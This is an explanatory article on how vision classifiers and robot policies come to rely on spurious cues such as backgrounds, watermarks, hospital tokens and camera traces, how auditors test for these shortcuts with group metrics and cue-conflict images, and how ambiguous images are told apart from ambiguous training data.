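# Finding and correcting misleading or ambiguous decision behaviour in vision models

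## How a vision model can be right for the wrong reason

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label. Its makers usually test it by measuring the share of correct labels on pictures they held back from training. A classifier may score well on this test by identifying an animal from the grass behind it, or a disease from the scanner that took the picture, but it will then fail when the grass or the scanner changes.

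A model shows "Clever Hans behaviour" when its correct answers come from a signal unrelated to the task. The term comes from a horse named Hans that tapped out the answers to arithmetic questions with its hoof. Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, exhibited Hans around Germany in the early 1900s, and in 1904 a commission of thirteen people concluded that nobody was playing a trick. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied who asked the questions, whether the questioner knew the answer, and whether Hans could see the questioner. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner but only 2 of 35 when he could not, and he failed if the questioner did not know the answer. Questioners unknowingly tensed as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when Hans reached it, and he stopped tapping when they relaxed.

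The best-known case in computer vision is a classifier that relied on a copyright tag to recognise horses. It had excellent scores on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs in which about a fifth of the horse pictures carry such a tag. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined the classifier using heatmaps, which show how much each part of an image contributed to a decision. The heatmaps for "horse" concentrated on the tag. Cutting the tag out of a horse picture sharply weakened the horse score, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from car to horse. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek and Müller, 2019), the organisers and competitors had overlooked the tags for many years.

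The classifier that relied on the tag used Fisher vectors, a summary of local image statistics, and was an older design than deep neural networks. A neural network tested on the same pictures responded to the horse and rider, and removing the tag hardly changed its output. However, the network recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding added at the image borders to make the pictures square, a fault that became apparent only when many heatmaps were clustered.

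The medical case is more serious, and the evidence for it is better. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia ranks above one without (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). A network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those two and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. But 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at NIH, so ranking patients by hospital alone scored 0.861. The joint network scored lower when tested within each hospital, with 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

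Zech and colleagues also trained a second network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from both hospitals. This shows that the image reveals the hospital, but not that the pneumonia network relies on that cue, meaning that changing the cue would change its decision. Stronger evidence of reliance comes from an experiment with training sets that differed only in how pneumonia cases were distributed between the two hospitals. When 5% of the X-rays from each hospital showed pneumonia, AUC was 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, AUC rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana set had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its AUC figures are imprecise, but the rise at the training hospitals and the fall in Indiana are hard to explain unless the network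 relied on the hospital cue.

It is less clear than later accounts suggest which parts of the X-rays revealed the hospital. The heatmaps highlighting a metal token in the corner of the X-ray come from the network that identified hospitals, not the one that detected pneumonia. Covering the token would probably have fixed very little, because the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from any one of about 36 of the 49 regions in an image, on average. Models that detect COVID-19 have the same problem. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, models lost half of their predictive performance at new hospitals, and training on X-rays from a single region did not prevent a similar drop.

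A cue is any visible property of an image that a model could use to decide, such as shape, background, colour cast or a watermark. A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and the label that holds in the collected data but not in the task. A shortcut is a spuriously correlated cue that the model uses.

### From pixels to a label

A network receives an image as a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. A convolutional network slides small filters, each a table of weights, over this grid. At every position it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath, adds up the products, and usually sets negative totals to zero. The result is a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. The next layer applies filters to these maps, so early filters respond to edges and colours and later ones to larger arrangements. The numbers that a unit or layer produces for a given image are its activations.

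A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector, called a token, that also encodes the patch's position. In every layer, each token takes in a weighted mixture of the other tokens' contents, with weights that the network computes from the tokens. A patch in one corner can therefore influence a patch in the opposite corner from the first layer on, whereas a convolutional network needs several layers to connect them.

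Both usually end with the same arithmetic. The network condenses its last activations into a list of numbers *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, and computes for each class *c* a score, the logit:

*z*_c = *b*_c + Σ_k *w*_ck · *a*_k

Here *w* and *b* are learned weights. Finally, softmax turns the logits into probabilities by dividing each exp(*z*_c) by the sum of these exponentials over all classes. With two classes, logits of 4 for "horse" and 1 for "car" give probabilities of 95% and 5%.

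Neither design marks which pixels belong to the object, so a copyright tag that raises *a*_k counts exactly as much as a mane that raises it by the same amount. A small experiment by Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, suggests that transformers' wider view does not reliably protect them from shortcuts. They trained both kinds of network to name four shapes whose surface texture strongly predicted the answer. When texture and shape agreed, the convolutional network scored 89.4% and the transformer 100%. When they disagreed, the scores fell to 5.6% and 3.8%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because both networks mostly named the class that went with the texture.

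### Why training settles on the easy cue

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. Standard training, called empirical risk minimisation, minimises the average loss over all training examples, which includes no term for the reasons behind the network's answers.

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 tissue slides, half healthy and half cancerous. Most of the healthy ones come from a hospital whose stain looks pink, and most of the cancerous ones come from a hospital whose stain looks purple. Colour matches diagnosis on 980 slides and is easy to compute, so a network can learn it early and get those 980 right. Those slides then contribute little to further training, because an example's gradient with respect to the logits shrinks as the predicted probability of its correct label nears 1. The training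 signal for learning about cells now comes mostly from the other 20 slides, and a large network can simply memorise them, as Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*.

Researchers call the preference for easy cues simplicity bias. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) define a feature as simpler when a boundary needs fewer straight pieces to separate the classes by it. They then made images that each had a handwritten digit above a photograph. One class paired a 0 with a car and the other paired a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. Four standard convolutional networks reached 100% accuracy. Randomly swapping the photographs did not change their output, but swapping the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. One of these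 networks scored 95.4% when given only the photographs, so the photographs were not too hard to learn.

Two further results suggest that the bias toward simple features is even stronger. Shah and colleagues proved that when a network with one hidden layer is trained on a simple and a complex feature, either of which is sufficient alone, the weight on the simple feature ends up roughly √*d* times as large as the weight on the complex one, where *d* is the number of input values. In artificial data where the simple feature was right 95% of the time and each complex feature was always right, the networks still used only the simple feature and stopped at about 95% accuracy, so the bias lowered accuracy even on ordinary test data.

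It is unclear how far this carries over to photographs. Shah and colleagues offer the wider claim as a conjecture, and Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that such demonstrations used partly artificial images because nobody had a general, rigorous definition of a feature. The result is also not always all-or-nothing. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) found that complex features kept some of their predictive power when the simple feature was informative for only some subgroups of the data. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) found that the dominant feature can change during training. A network trained on coloured digits learned colour first, and the digit's shape became dominant only later. The network relied more on colour when the images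 were noisy, and less when it was updated on fewer images at a time.

The amount of training data may determine which cue a network learns. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression, where the best rule minimises the combined length of its own description and whatever it leaves unexplained. On the slides above, recording which 20 of the 1,000 break the colour rule takes about 141 bits. A flawless rule about cells is therefore better only if describing it takes fewer than 141 bits more than describing the colour rule, which is a very small allowance. With 100,000 slides and the same 2% of exceptions, the allowance grows to about 14,000 bits. The slide arithmetic is only an illustration; Marty and colleagues tested their theory on a partly artificial benchmark. The theory also implies that more data can help a network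 learn an unreliable cue if that cue is the more complicated one.

### Three things called ambiguous

An image can be ambiguous. A smudged digit may be a 4 or a 9, and a photograph of a laptop on a desk fits both "laptop" and "desk". The model should then spread probability over the candidate labels, because forcing a single answer hides the fact that others could also apply.

Training data can be ambiguous even when every image in it is clear. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could solve this task by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nobody could tell from those images alone which rule the researchers meant. The network learned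 position, and did no better than guessing once position no longer gave the answer. Researchers call this ambiguity underspecification, and the remedy is new images in which the cues point to different answers.

Finally, a unit inside the network can be ambiguous to the person inspecting it. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and car bonnets, so that person cannot tell from its activation alone which of them is present. This makes the network harder to explain, but its decisions may still be sound.

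A shortcut differs from all of these because the picture may be clear, the unit easy to interpret, and the model confident but wrong. In the experiments of Shah and colleagues, confidence stayed high even when the complex features contradicted the simple one. A low probability is therefore a poor warning sign for a shortcut, though a reasonable one for a smudged digit. A shortcut can also arise when the training data is unambiguous. In the slide example, 20 images rule out colour as the answer, but standard training can still produce a model that relies on it.

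### What counts as a shortcut

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training images and on new images from the same source, but fails on systematically different images where the intended rule still works. This differs from ordinary overfitting, where a rule fits the training images but fails on new images from the same source. A test set drawn at random from the same collection, however large, therefore cannot expose a shortcut.

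Li and colleagues find two other definitions in use. One requires that the cue's link to the label is not causal, and the other that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to the image destroy the cue. The definitions can classify the same cue differently. Zech and colleagues describe chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A model that detects the tube may pass a test at new hospitals that treat the condition, yet miss untreated patients in the emergency room. For an audit, the causal definition seems safer, with failure on new data treated as evidence rather than as the criterion.

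Li and colleagues also propose a measure of shortcut bias, which can be computed from pairs of coloured digits. Each pair scores 1 if the model gives both images the same label and 0 if not, minus 1 if their true labels match. *S*_colour is the average score over pairs that differ in colour but share a digit class, and *S*_digit is the average over pairs that share a colour but differ in digit class. Colour is a shortcut relative to the digit if *S*_colour is below *S*_digit, and the size of the bias is (*S*_digit − *S*_colour)/2. A model that uses only colour has an *S*_colour of −1 and an *S*_digit of 1, so its bias is 1. A model that uses only the digit has 0 for both, so its bias is 0.

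From this they prove that any model with imperfect accuracy has some shortcut. This is close to true by construction, because their definition of a feature is loose enough to include the model's own output. The measure is useful for testing a cue that somebody has already named, but it does not find new ones.

This literature is hard to read partly because several communities study the same failure and, as Delzer and Bender complain, mostly cite their own work. Work on shortcut learning and Clever Hans behaviour tends to start from the failure and its explanation, while work on simplicity bias tends to start from the training process. Distributionally robust optimisation trains a model for the worst case in a set of possible data distributions instead of the average. Invariant risk minimisation looks for features whose link to the label is stable across environments, such as different hospitals.

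### Counting errors by group

The robustness literature supplied the bookkeeping that most of these communities now share. A group is the set of all images that have the same class and the same state of a given cue. The 1,000 slides form four groups, and a model that uses only colour does this:

| Group | Slides | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, pink | 490 | 490 | 100% |
| Healthy, purple | 10 | 0 | 0% |
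| Cancerous, pink | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Cancerous, purple | 490 | 490 | 100% |

Overall accuracy is 980 out of 1,000, or 98%. Average group accuracy, the unweighted mean of the four percentages, is 50%, the same as random guessing. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest of the four, is 0%. A model that examines the cells and is right on 95% of the slides in every group scores 95% on all three measures. Ranking the two models by overall accuracy would therefore favour the first, even though it cannot recognise cancer.

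The groups of 10 are minority groups, which are rare in training because they break the spurious correlation. Delzer and Bender used the same proportions, with 800 images for training and 200 for validation, which left two validation images in each minority group. Accuracy in such a group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Group metrics also require someone to know the cue and label it, which nobody had done for the copyright tag.

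An auditor first tests the model on images in which the suspected cues and the object point to different labels, and scores it separately on each group of images. Heatmaps and inspection of the network's internal units can then reveal cues that nobody suspected, and editing the image or the activations confirms whether the decision depends on them. The auditor also needs to check the explanations, since a heatmap can look sensible but misdescribe the computation. Correction follows, and the auditor evaluates it on images that were not used to make it.

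## Testing the model on images that separate the cues

An auditor needs only a model's answers to test it on images in which a cue and the object disagree, so the test is possible even if the owner keeps the model closed. Pfungst used the same design when he tested Hans with questioners who did not know the right answer.

### Listing cues and counting images

The best place to look for candidate cues is in how the images were collected. Anything that differed between classes during collection is a candidate, such as the place, the season, the camera or the software that saved the file. *ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) provides a more general checklist of sixteen factors, including pose, lighting and background. Human annotators labelled these factors in images from ImageNet, a collection of web photographs that researchers mostly use in a version with 1,000 classes.

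The auditor then counts the test images for each combination of class and cue. If a combination has no images, the model's accuracy on it is unknown, however high the overall score. With only 60 images, an accuracy near 50% is uncertain by about 13 percentage points in either direction, and reducing that to 5 points takes about 385 images. If photographs of a combination are rare outside the collection too, the auditor has to make them, usually by cutting out objects and pasting them onto new backgrounds.

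### Waterbirds and UrbanCars

Waterbirds is the standard example of a test set made by pasting. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) cut birds out of labelled photographs and pasted them onto scenes of water (ocean or lakes) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the 4,795 training images, 95% of the waterbirds (gulls, pelicans, mallards and others) appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Only 56 images show a waterbird on land, which implies that roughly 180 show a landbird on water. The test set has 5,794 images, according to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023), and splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, so it has enough images to measure accuracy on the combinations that are rare in training.

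Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on these images. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average, with each group weighted by its share of the training set, but only 60.0% in the worst group. Training accuracy was 100% even in the worst group, so the problem appeared only in testing.

A group's score can also hide differences between the images in it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species in the minority group of Waterbirds, and worst-group accuracy dropped notably for most of the training methods compared. A worst-group score therefore applies to the birds tested and may not hold for other waterbirds on land.

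Waterbirds has one planted cue, while real images contain many. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built UrbanCars with two. Each image has a car in the centre, a background and a smaller object on the right. The model must tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickup trucks. In training, 95% of urban cars have an urban background such as an alley, and 95% have an urban object such as a fire hydrant. Country cars have the same proportions of country roads and farm animals. The two cues vary independently, so both match the car in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the 8,000 training images. Accuracy under standard training, calculated from the results in the supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), was as follows:

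| Background | Object | Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Usual | 7,220 | 99.2% |
| Unusual | Usual | 380 | 82.3% |
| Usual | Unusual | 380 | 86.4% |
| Unusual | Unusual | 20 | 28.4% |

Overall accuracy, weighted by the training shares, was 97.6%. An auditor who tested only the background would report a loss of about 15 points, and one who tested only the object would report about 11, but accuracy fell by 69 points when both cues were unusual. We would expect this if the network adds up evidence, because the car plus one agreeing cue usually outweighs one disagreeing cue, but the car alone rarely outweighs two. The test set has only 500 images, about 125 of them with both cues unusual, so the 28.4% accuracy on those images is uncertain by about 8 points, which is small compared with the loss. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) found the same pattern in a newer run, with losses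 of 8.3, 10.1 and 61.4 points.

The cars in one group of images may be harder to classify than those in another, which can distort comparisons between groups. Swapping the cue within a single image avoids this problem. This is easy with UrbanCars because its images are built from separate layers, so a researcher can replace the background without using software to fill in missing pixels. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) swaps in backgrounds of the opposite type. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, swapping the background changed the standard model's answer in 22.9% of cases, and swapping the object changed it in 18.0%.

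Spawrious uses a text-to-image model to generate dogs of different breeds in specified surroundings, instead of pasting them onto backgrounds. One version ties each breed to a single background during training, and another ties groups of breeds to groups of backgrounds. The dogs have no cut edges, although a generator can introduce other regularities.

### Backgrounds, watermarks and textures in ImageNet

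Pasting an object onto a new background can lower accuracy by itself, because it leaves rough edges and mismatched lighting. ImageNet-9, which covers nine broad classes, controls for this by comparing two sets of pasted images. One set puts each object on a background from its own class, and the other on a background from a random class. Both sets have the cut edges, so the difference in accuracy reflects the background. In the supplement's results, a ResNet-50 scored 5.2 points lower on the random-class backgrounds.

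A tester can also add a cue to every image. Li, Evtimov and colleagues noticed that many ImageNet training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, while no carton picture in the validation set has one. They laid a semi-transparent watermark over every validation image. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, but its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points. The rise is better evidence than the fall that the model uses the watermark to recognise cartons, because a watermark that merely obscured the picture would have made cartons harder to recognise too.

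The effect depended heavily on the watermark's text. The original wording lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 27 points, a simpler row of Chinese characters by 6, and Korean text by 12. A small effect in such a test may only mean that the tester drew the cue badly. Larger pretrained models were less affected. A version of CLIP, which learns by matching images with captions, lost 4.4 points overall and gained 12 on cartons. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so that gain amounts to six images.

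Texture is harder to isolate because a tester can't cut it out and paste it elsewhere. In 2019 Geirhos and colleagues introduced cue-conflict images, which combine the outline of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. The tester counts how often the model names each of the two classes.

Park and colleagues built a similar test by overlaying a texture on each photograph in a ten-class set. They fitted simple classifiers to the outputs of pretrained networks (and to raw pixels), and varied how often the texture matched the label during fitting. When it matched only by chance, the classifiers were right on 56.9% of conflict images and named the texture's class on 4.9%. Errors spread evenly over the nine wrong classes would give 4.8%, so the texture did not visibly bias the classifiers toward its class. When the texture always matched during fitting, accuracy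 on conflict images was 11.4%, and nearly all the errors named the texture's class (85.5% of conflict images).

Park and colleagues also tested the classifiers on images with the texture removed and the object left in. Those trained with a perfectly matching texture got 35.6% right, compared with 65.9% for those trained with a texture that matched only at chance level. The first group had thus learned less about the objects, in addition to being misled when the texture conflicted with the object.

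A model that does well on this test can do badly after further training. Park and colleagues trained two complete networks on images whose texture predicted the class no better than chance, and the networks named the texture's class on only 6.8% of conflict images. After one pass through new training data in which the texture was highly predictive, they did so on 82.7%. An auditor should therefore repeat the test after every round of fine-tuning (further training for a particular task).

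### When nobody has named the cue

All these tests depend on somebody having thought of the cue. Slice discovery methods instead search the test data for subsets, or slices, where the model makes unusually many errors. A typical method runs the model on labelled images and records its mistakes. A separate pretrained network turns each image into a vector, so that similar images lie close together, and a clustering algorithm looks for neighbourhoods with many mistakes. A person or a vision-language model then describes what the images in each neighbourhood share. *Trust through Transparency* (Moayeri, 2025) uses auxiliary models to organise data and describe the subsets where a model performs poorly, such as images of otters out of water.

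The carton class shows why this search is useful but awkward. ResNet-50 correctly classified 48% of ordinary validation cartons, compared with 76% of all images, so even comparing accuracy by class would have flagged cartons. But the flagged images look normal. They all lack the watermark, and a person would have to look at the training images to discover that.

Rare combinations of cues are harder to find. If an auditor drew 1,000 new images in the same proportions as the UrbanCars training set, the model would make about 24 errors at the accuracies in the table. About eight would be among the roughly 47 images where only the background is unusual, so a search might well find that pattern. Only two or three images would have both cues unusual, and the evidence for the worst failure would be one or two errors. There is about an 8% chance that the sample would include no such images.

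If the background always matched the car, the search would find nothing. A model that used only the background and one that used only the car would both answer correctly on every image, so nobody could tell them apart from the images, labels and answers alone.

Information from inside the model does not automatically solve this. In *Detecting Spurious Correlations via Robust Visual Concepts in Real and AI-Generated Image*, Dammu and Shah (2023) trained an additional model for each class to predict the classifier's mistakes from its activations and gradients. They treated what these models learned as a guide to reliable features, and flagged images where the classifier seemed to rely on something else. They acknowledge that the additional model may mistake a shortcut for a reliable feature if the shortcut has no counterexamples, and they suggest testing on a different dataset built for the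 same purpose. Their method flagged roughly 35% to 40% of test images as potential cases, and they left human checks of how many were real to future work.

### Camera traces in pretrained encoders

A list of cues to test will probably miss those that people cannot see. JPEG compression, resizing and camera settings leave faint patterns in an image's pixels. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos et al., 2026) tested whether these patterns interfere with recognition in encoders, the pretrained networks that turn images into vectors for other systems to use.

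Their compression test labels an image by finding the most similar reference images and copying their label. In one run, reference images of the correct class have the same compression as the test image, and all the others have a different one. The other run reverses this. An encoder unaffected by compression would be equally accurate in both runs, so the difference in accuracy measures how much compression interferes. A similar test for cameras checks whether an encoder can match a smartphone photograph with a digital-camera photograph of the same subject when the wrong answers come from one kind of camera or the other.

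Stojnić and colleagues argue that encoders pick up these traces because they correlate with the subject. Compression is more closely tied to class in the 21,000-class version of ImageNet than in the 1,000-class version, and encoders pretrained on the larger version were consistently more sensitive to it. The training recipes also differed slightly, so the researchers ran a controlled experiment. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings and varied how often its training images used that setting. The more often the images used it, the more compression interfered with recognition. Sensitivity to resizing and camera make also rose, although the researchers had changed only compression.

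When the correlation between class and JPEG setting was strong, accuracy fell on the original test images but rose on test images recompressed to keep that correlation. A laboratory that took its test images from the same source as its training images would have seen only the improvement.

Captioned images have similar correlations. In LAION, a very large collection of captioned web images, pictures of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. Stojnić and colleagues trained networks on three sets of 6.4 million LAION images in which topic and camera settings were correlated to different degrees. Networks trained on the set with the strongest correlation consistently showed the most interference.

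The interference seems modest under natural conditions. Networks trained on images from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, showed differences of 2.0 points for compression and 6.1 for resizing, which Stojnić and colleagues describe as comparable to the results of training on real ImageNet photographs. They also suggest that generated images reproduce camera and processing traces, which is a reason for caution with test sets like Spawrious. There is some evidence that the traces also matter outside these tests. Adding colour changes, blur and greyscale conversion during training reduced sensitivity to the traces and raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on sketches of ImageNet classes from 26.4% to 30.0%, though these changes may also help with sketches for other reasons.

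### Robot policies that follow the scene

The same test works for systems that act. A vision-language-action model receives camera images and a written instruction and produces a robot's movements. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained several of these models on two simulated tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle. They then crossed the pairs, giving the instruction for one task with the camera angle of the other. Besides success, they recorded how often the robot attempted the task that belonged to the camera angle. The results for the largest difference in angle were:

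| Model | Success, matched | Success, crossed | Followed the camera angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| π0.5 | 66% | 0% | 100% |
| MiniVLA | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 37% | 4% | 45% |
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |

SmolVLA failed in 90% of crossed trials without ever attempting the other task. Success rates alone would make it look almost as dependent on the shortcut as π0, but it had a different problem. The models learned from the same demonstrations, so one model passing an audit does not show that another trained on the same data would pass. It may not even show that a second training run of the same model would pass, since the 45% for SmolVLA-V1 averages three runs that varied widely.

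Gerigk and colleagues repeated the test on a physical robot that had to place a cup on the left or right. During training, the cup's colour always matched the correct side. In crossed trials, SmolVLA-V1 succeeded 57.5% of the time and followed the colour 17.5% of the time. When training also paired one side with a blue towel in the background, the model succeeded in every matched trial and followed the cues in every crossed trial. Each condition had only one training run and 40 crossed trials, but the increase from 17.5% to 100% is too large to be explained by chance variation between trials.

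Another remedy, task scrubbing, makes it harder during training to tell the task from the images. In simulation, it cut π0's shortcut rate from 99% to 0% and raised its success in crossed trials to 48%. With π0.5, it worked in two of three training runs, but in the third the model still followed the camera angle about 90% of the time.

### Which cue, and where

Passing all of these tests shows only that a model avoids the tested cues. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that the model may still rely on a shortcut nobody thought of, so passing does not establish that it uses meaningful features.

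A failed test can also be hard to interpret. Replacing a lake with a forest changes the colour, texture and horizon at once. A lower score on waterbirds in forests therefore suggests that the background mattered, but does not show which part of it mattered or where the misleading evidence is in a particular photograph. The towel experiment has a similar problem, because the cup colour and the towel indicated the same side. Comparing it with the colour-only experiment suggests that the towel mattered more, but the two models were trained separately.

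Some errors may not have a single responsible cue. In UrbanCars, the model is right only 28.4% of the time when both the background and the object are unusual, but more than 80% of the time when only one of them is. Many of these errors probably occur only when both cues are unusual. Restoring either the usual background or the usual object would then remove the error, so a tester who tried only one would blame whichever cue they restored.

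## Separating ambiguous images from ambiguous training data

When a classifier gives "cat" and "dog" 50% each, either the picture or the training data may be ambiguous. More training data will not help if the picture is too blurry for anyone to tell which animal it shows, but it may help if it was unclear from the training images which cue separates the two animals.

### Counting how people vote

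The most direct way to find out whether an image is ambiguous is to show it to many people. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, did this for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, deer and truck. They collected 511,400 judgments on its 10,000 test images, about 51 per image, and published the spread of answers as CIFAR-10H. With 51 votes, an even split has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, which is small enough to distinguish a 50/50 image from a clear one, but not from a 60/40 one.

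The usual measure of how far a model's probabilities *q* are from the vote shares *p* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(*p*, *q*) = Σ_c *p*_c · log(*p*_c / *q*_c)

The divergence is zero when the model's probabilities match the proportions of people who chose each label, and it grows without limit as the model's probability for a label that people chose approaches zero. Suppose 60% of people call an image a cat and 40% a dog. A model that answers 60/40 has a divergence of 0 and one that answers 99/1 has a divergence of 1.18 (with natural logarithms), although accuracy counts both as correct.

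A model can also train on the vote shares, called soft labels, instead of the single most popular label. Peterson and colleagues trained eight convolutional network designs both ways. Soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 images, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a set of less similar images, in which zebras, for example, counted as horses. The networks also became much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

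With a modern pretrained encoder, soft labels no longer improve accuracy but still improve the probabilities. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers on the outputs of DINOv2, an encoder that learns from unlabelled images. They used 1,103 CIFAR-10H images, selected to cover the full range of human agreement. Accuracy was 78.5% with single labels and 78.1% with soft labels, a difference well within chance. Soft labels reduced the divergence from the human votes from 0.596 to 0.406 and raised the correlation between the model's uncertainty and people's disagreement from 0.35 to 0.49. Even at 0.49, the model's uncertainty is only a rough guide to which images people find hard. Matching the votes is also a limited goal. As *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) points out, it measures the quality of the probabilities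 but not whether the decisions are good.

Collecting fifty votes per image is expensive. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) recovered much of the detail in CIFAR-10H from far fewer people by asking each person how probable different labels were. Generating ambiguous images with a known spread of labels seems cheaper still, but the intended spread may be wrong. When people relabelled one such synthetic set for *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), they disagreed on 80.5% of the images, and on about a third of them the majority chose a different label from the original.

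ImageNet has a different problem, since its photographs are often clear but show several things. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had seven trained annotators relabel all 50,000 validation images using suggestions from models. A third of the images had more than one valid label. One picture labelled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk, a phone and a window shade. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that contained nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. The new labels are sets without vote shares, so they show which answers are acceptable but not how often people would choose each one.

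Scoring against these sets changes some models' results much more than others. EVA-02, an encoder fine-tuned on ImageNet, rose from 91.33% to 91.38%, while GPT-5.4, a general model that takes both text and images, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. Some of the increase comes from more lenient scoring, since any valid label now counts as correct. But on the 2,763 images with one valid label and a wrong original label, GPT-5.4 gave the corrected answer 46% of the time and EVA-02 36%. One explanation is that models trained on ImageNet have learned the patterns in its labelling. An auditor looking for clusters of errors should therefore check the labels first, because some clusters will consist of correct answers marked wrong.

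### Splitting the uncertainty of several networks

Most collections have only one label per image. A common substitute for votes is an ensemble, which is several copies of a network trained from different random starting weights. Its uncertainty is measurable as entropy, *H*(*p*) = −Σ_c *p*_c · log₂ *p*_c, which is 0 bits for a certain answer and 1 bit for an even choice between two labels. For *M* networks with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_M and mean *p̄*, the entropy splits into two parts:

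*H*(*p̄*) = (1/*M*) Σ_m *H*(*p*_m) + *D*

The first part is the average entropy of the individual networks. The remainder, *D*, measures their disagreement as the average KL divergence of each network's predicted probabilities from the mean, so it is zero only when all the networks give the same probabilities. According to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), this split is standard in several applications, including choosing which images to label next. Researchers call the first part aleatoric uncertainty (chance in the data) and the second epistemic uncertainty (lack of knowledge).

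Here is the calculation for two networks and two labels:

| "Cat", network A | "Cat", network B | Total (bits) | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 10% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

The mean is 50/50 in each of the top three rows, so the rows can't be distinguished by the average alone. If both networks give 50/50, the image itself is probably ambiguous. If they give opposite labels with certainty, the image contains enough evidence for each network to classify it, but training did not determine which evidence to use. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates the distinction with a weather forecaster, who can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or can estimate it at 20% but be unsure of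 that estimate for lack of data.

### Doubts about the split

Researchers disagree about what the second row of the table means. *Position* (2025) points out that two networks certain of opposite labels have the highest possible epistemic uncertainty if the term means disagreement. If it means the range of models that are still plausible, their uncertainty is close to zero, because only two models remain. Under this second definition, uncertainty is highest when an ensemble's probabilities for "cat" are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The entropy formula gives such an ensemble only 0.28 bits of disagreement, compared with 1 bit for the two opposed networks.

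One reply is to replace entropy with variance. For each label, *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) uses the average of *p*(1 − *p*) for the aleatoric part and the variance of *p* across networks for the epistemic part. It argues that this avoids several formal defects of the entropy version. It does not settle the dispute about the second row, because the variance is still higher for the two opposed networks (0.25) than for the evenly spread ensemble (about 0.08).

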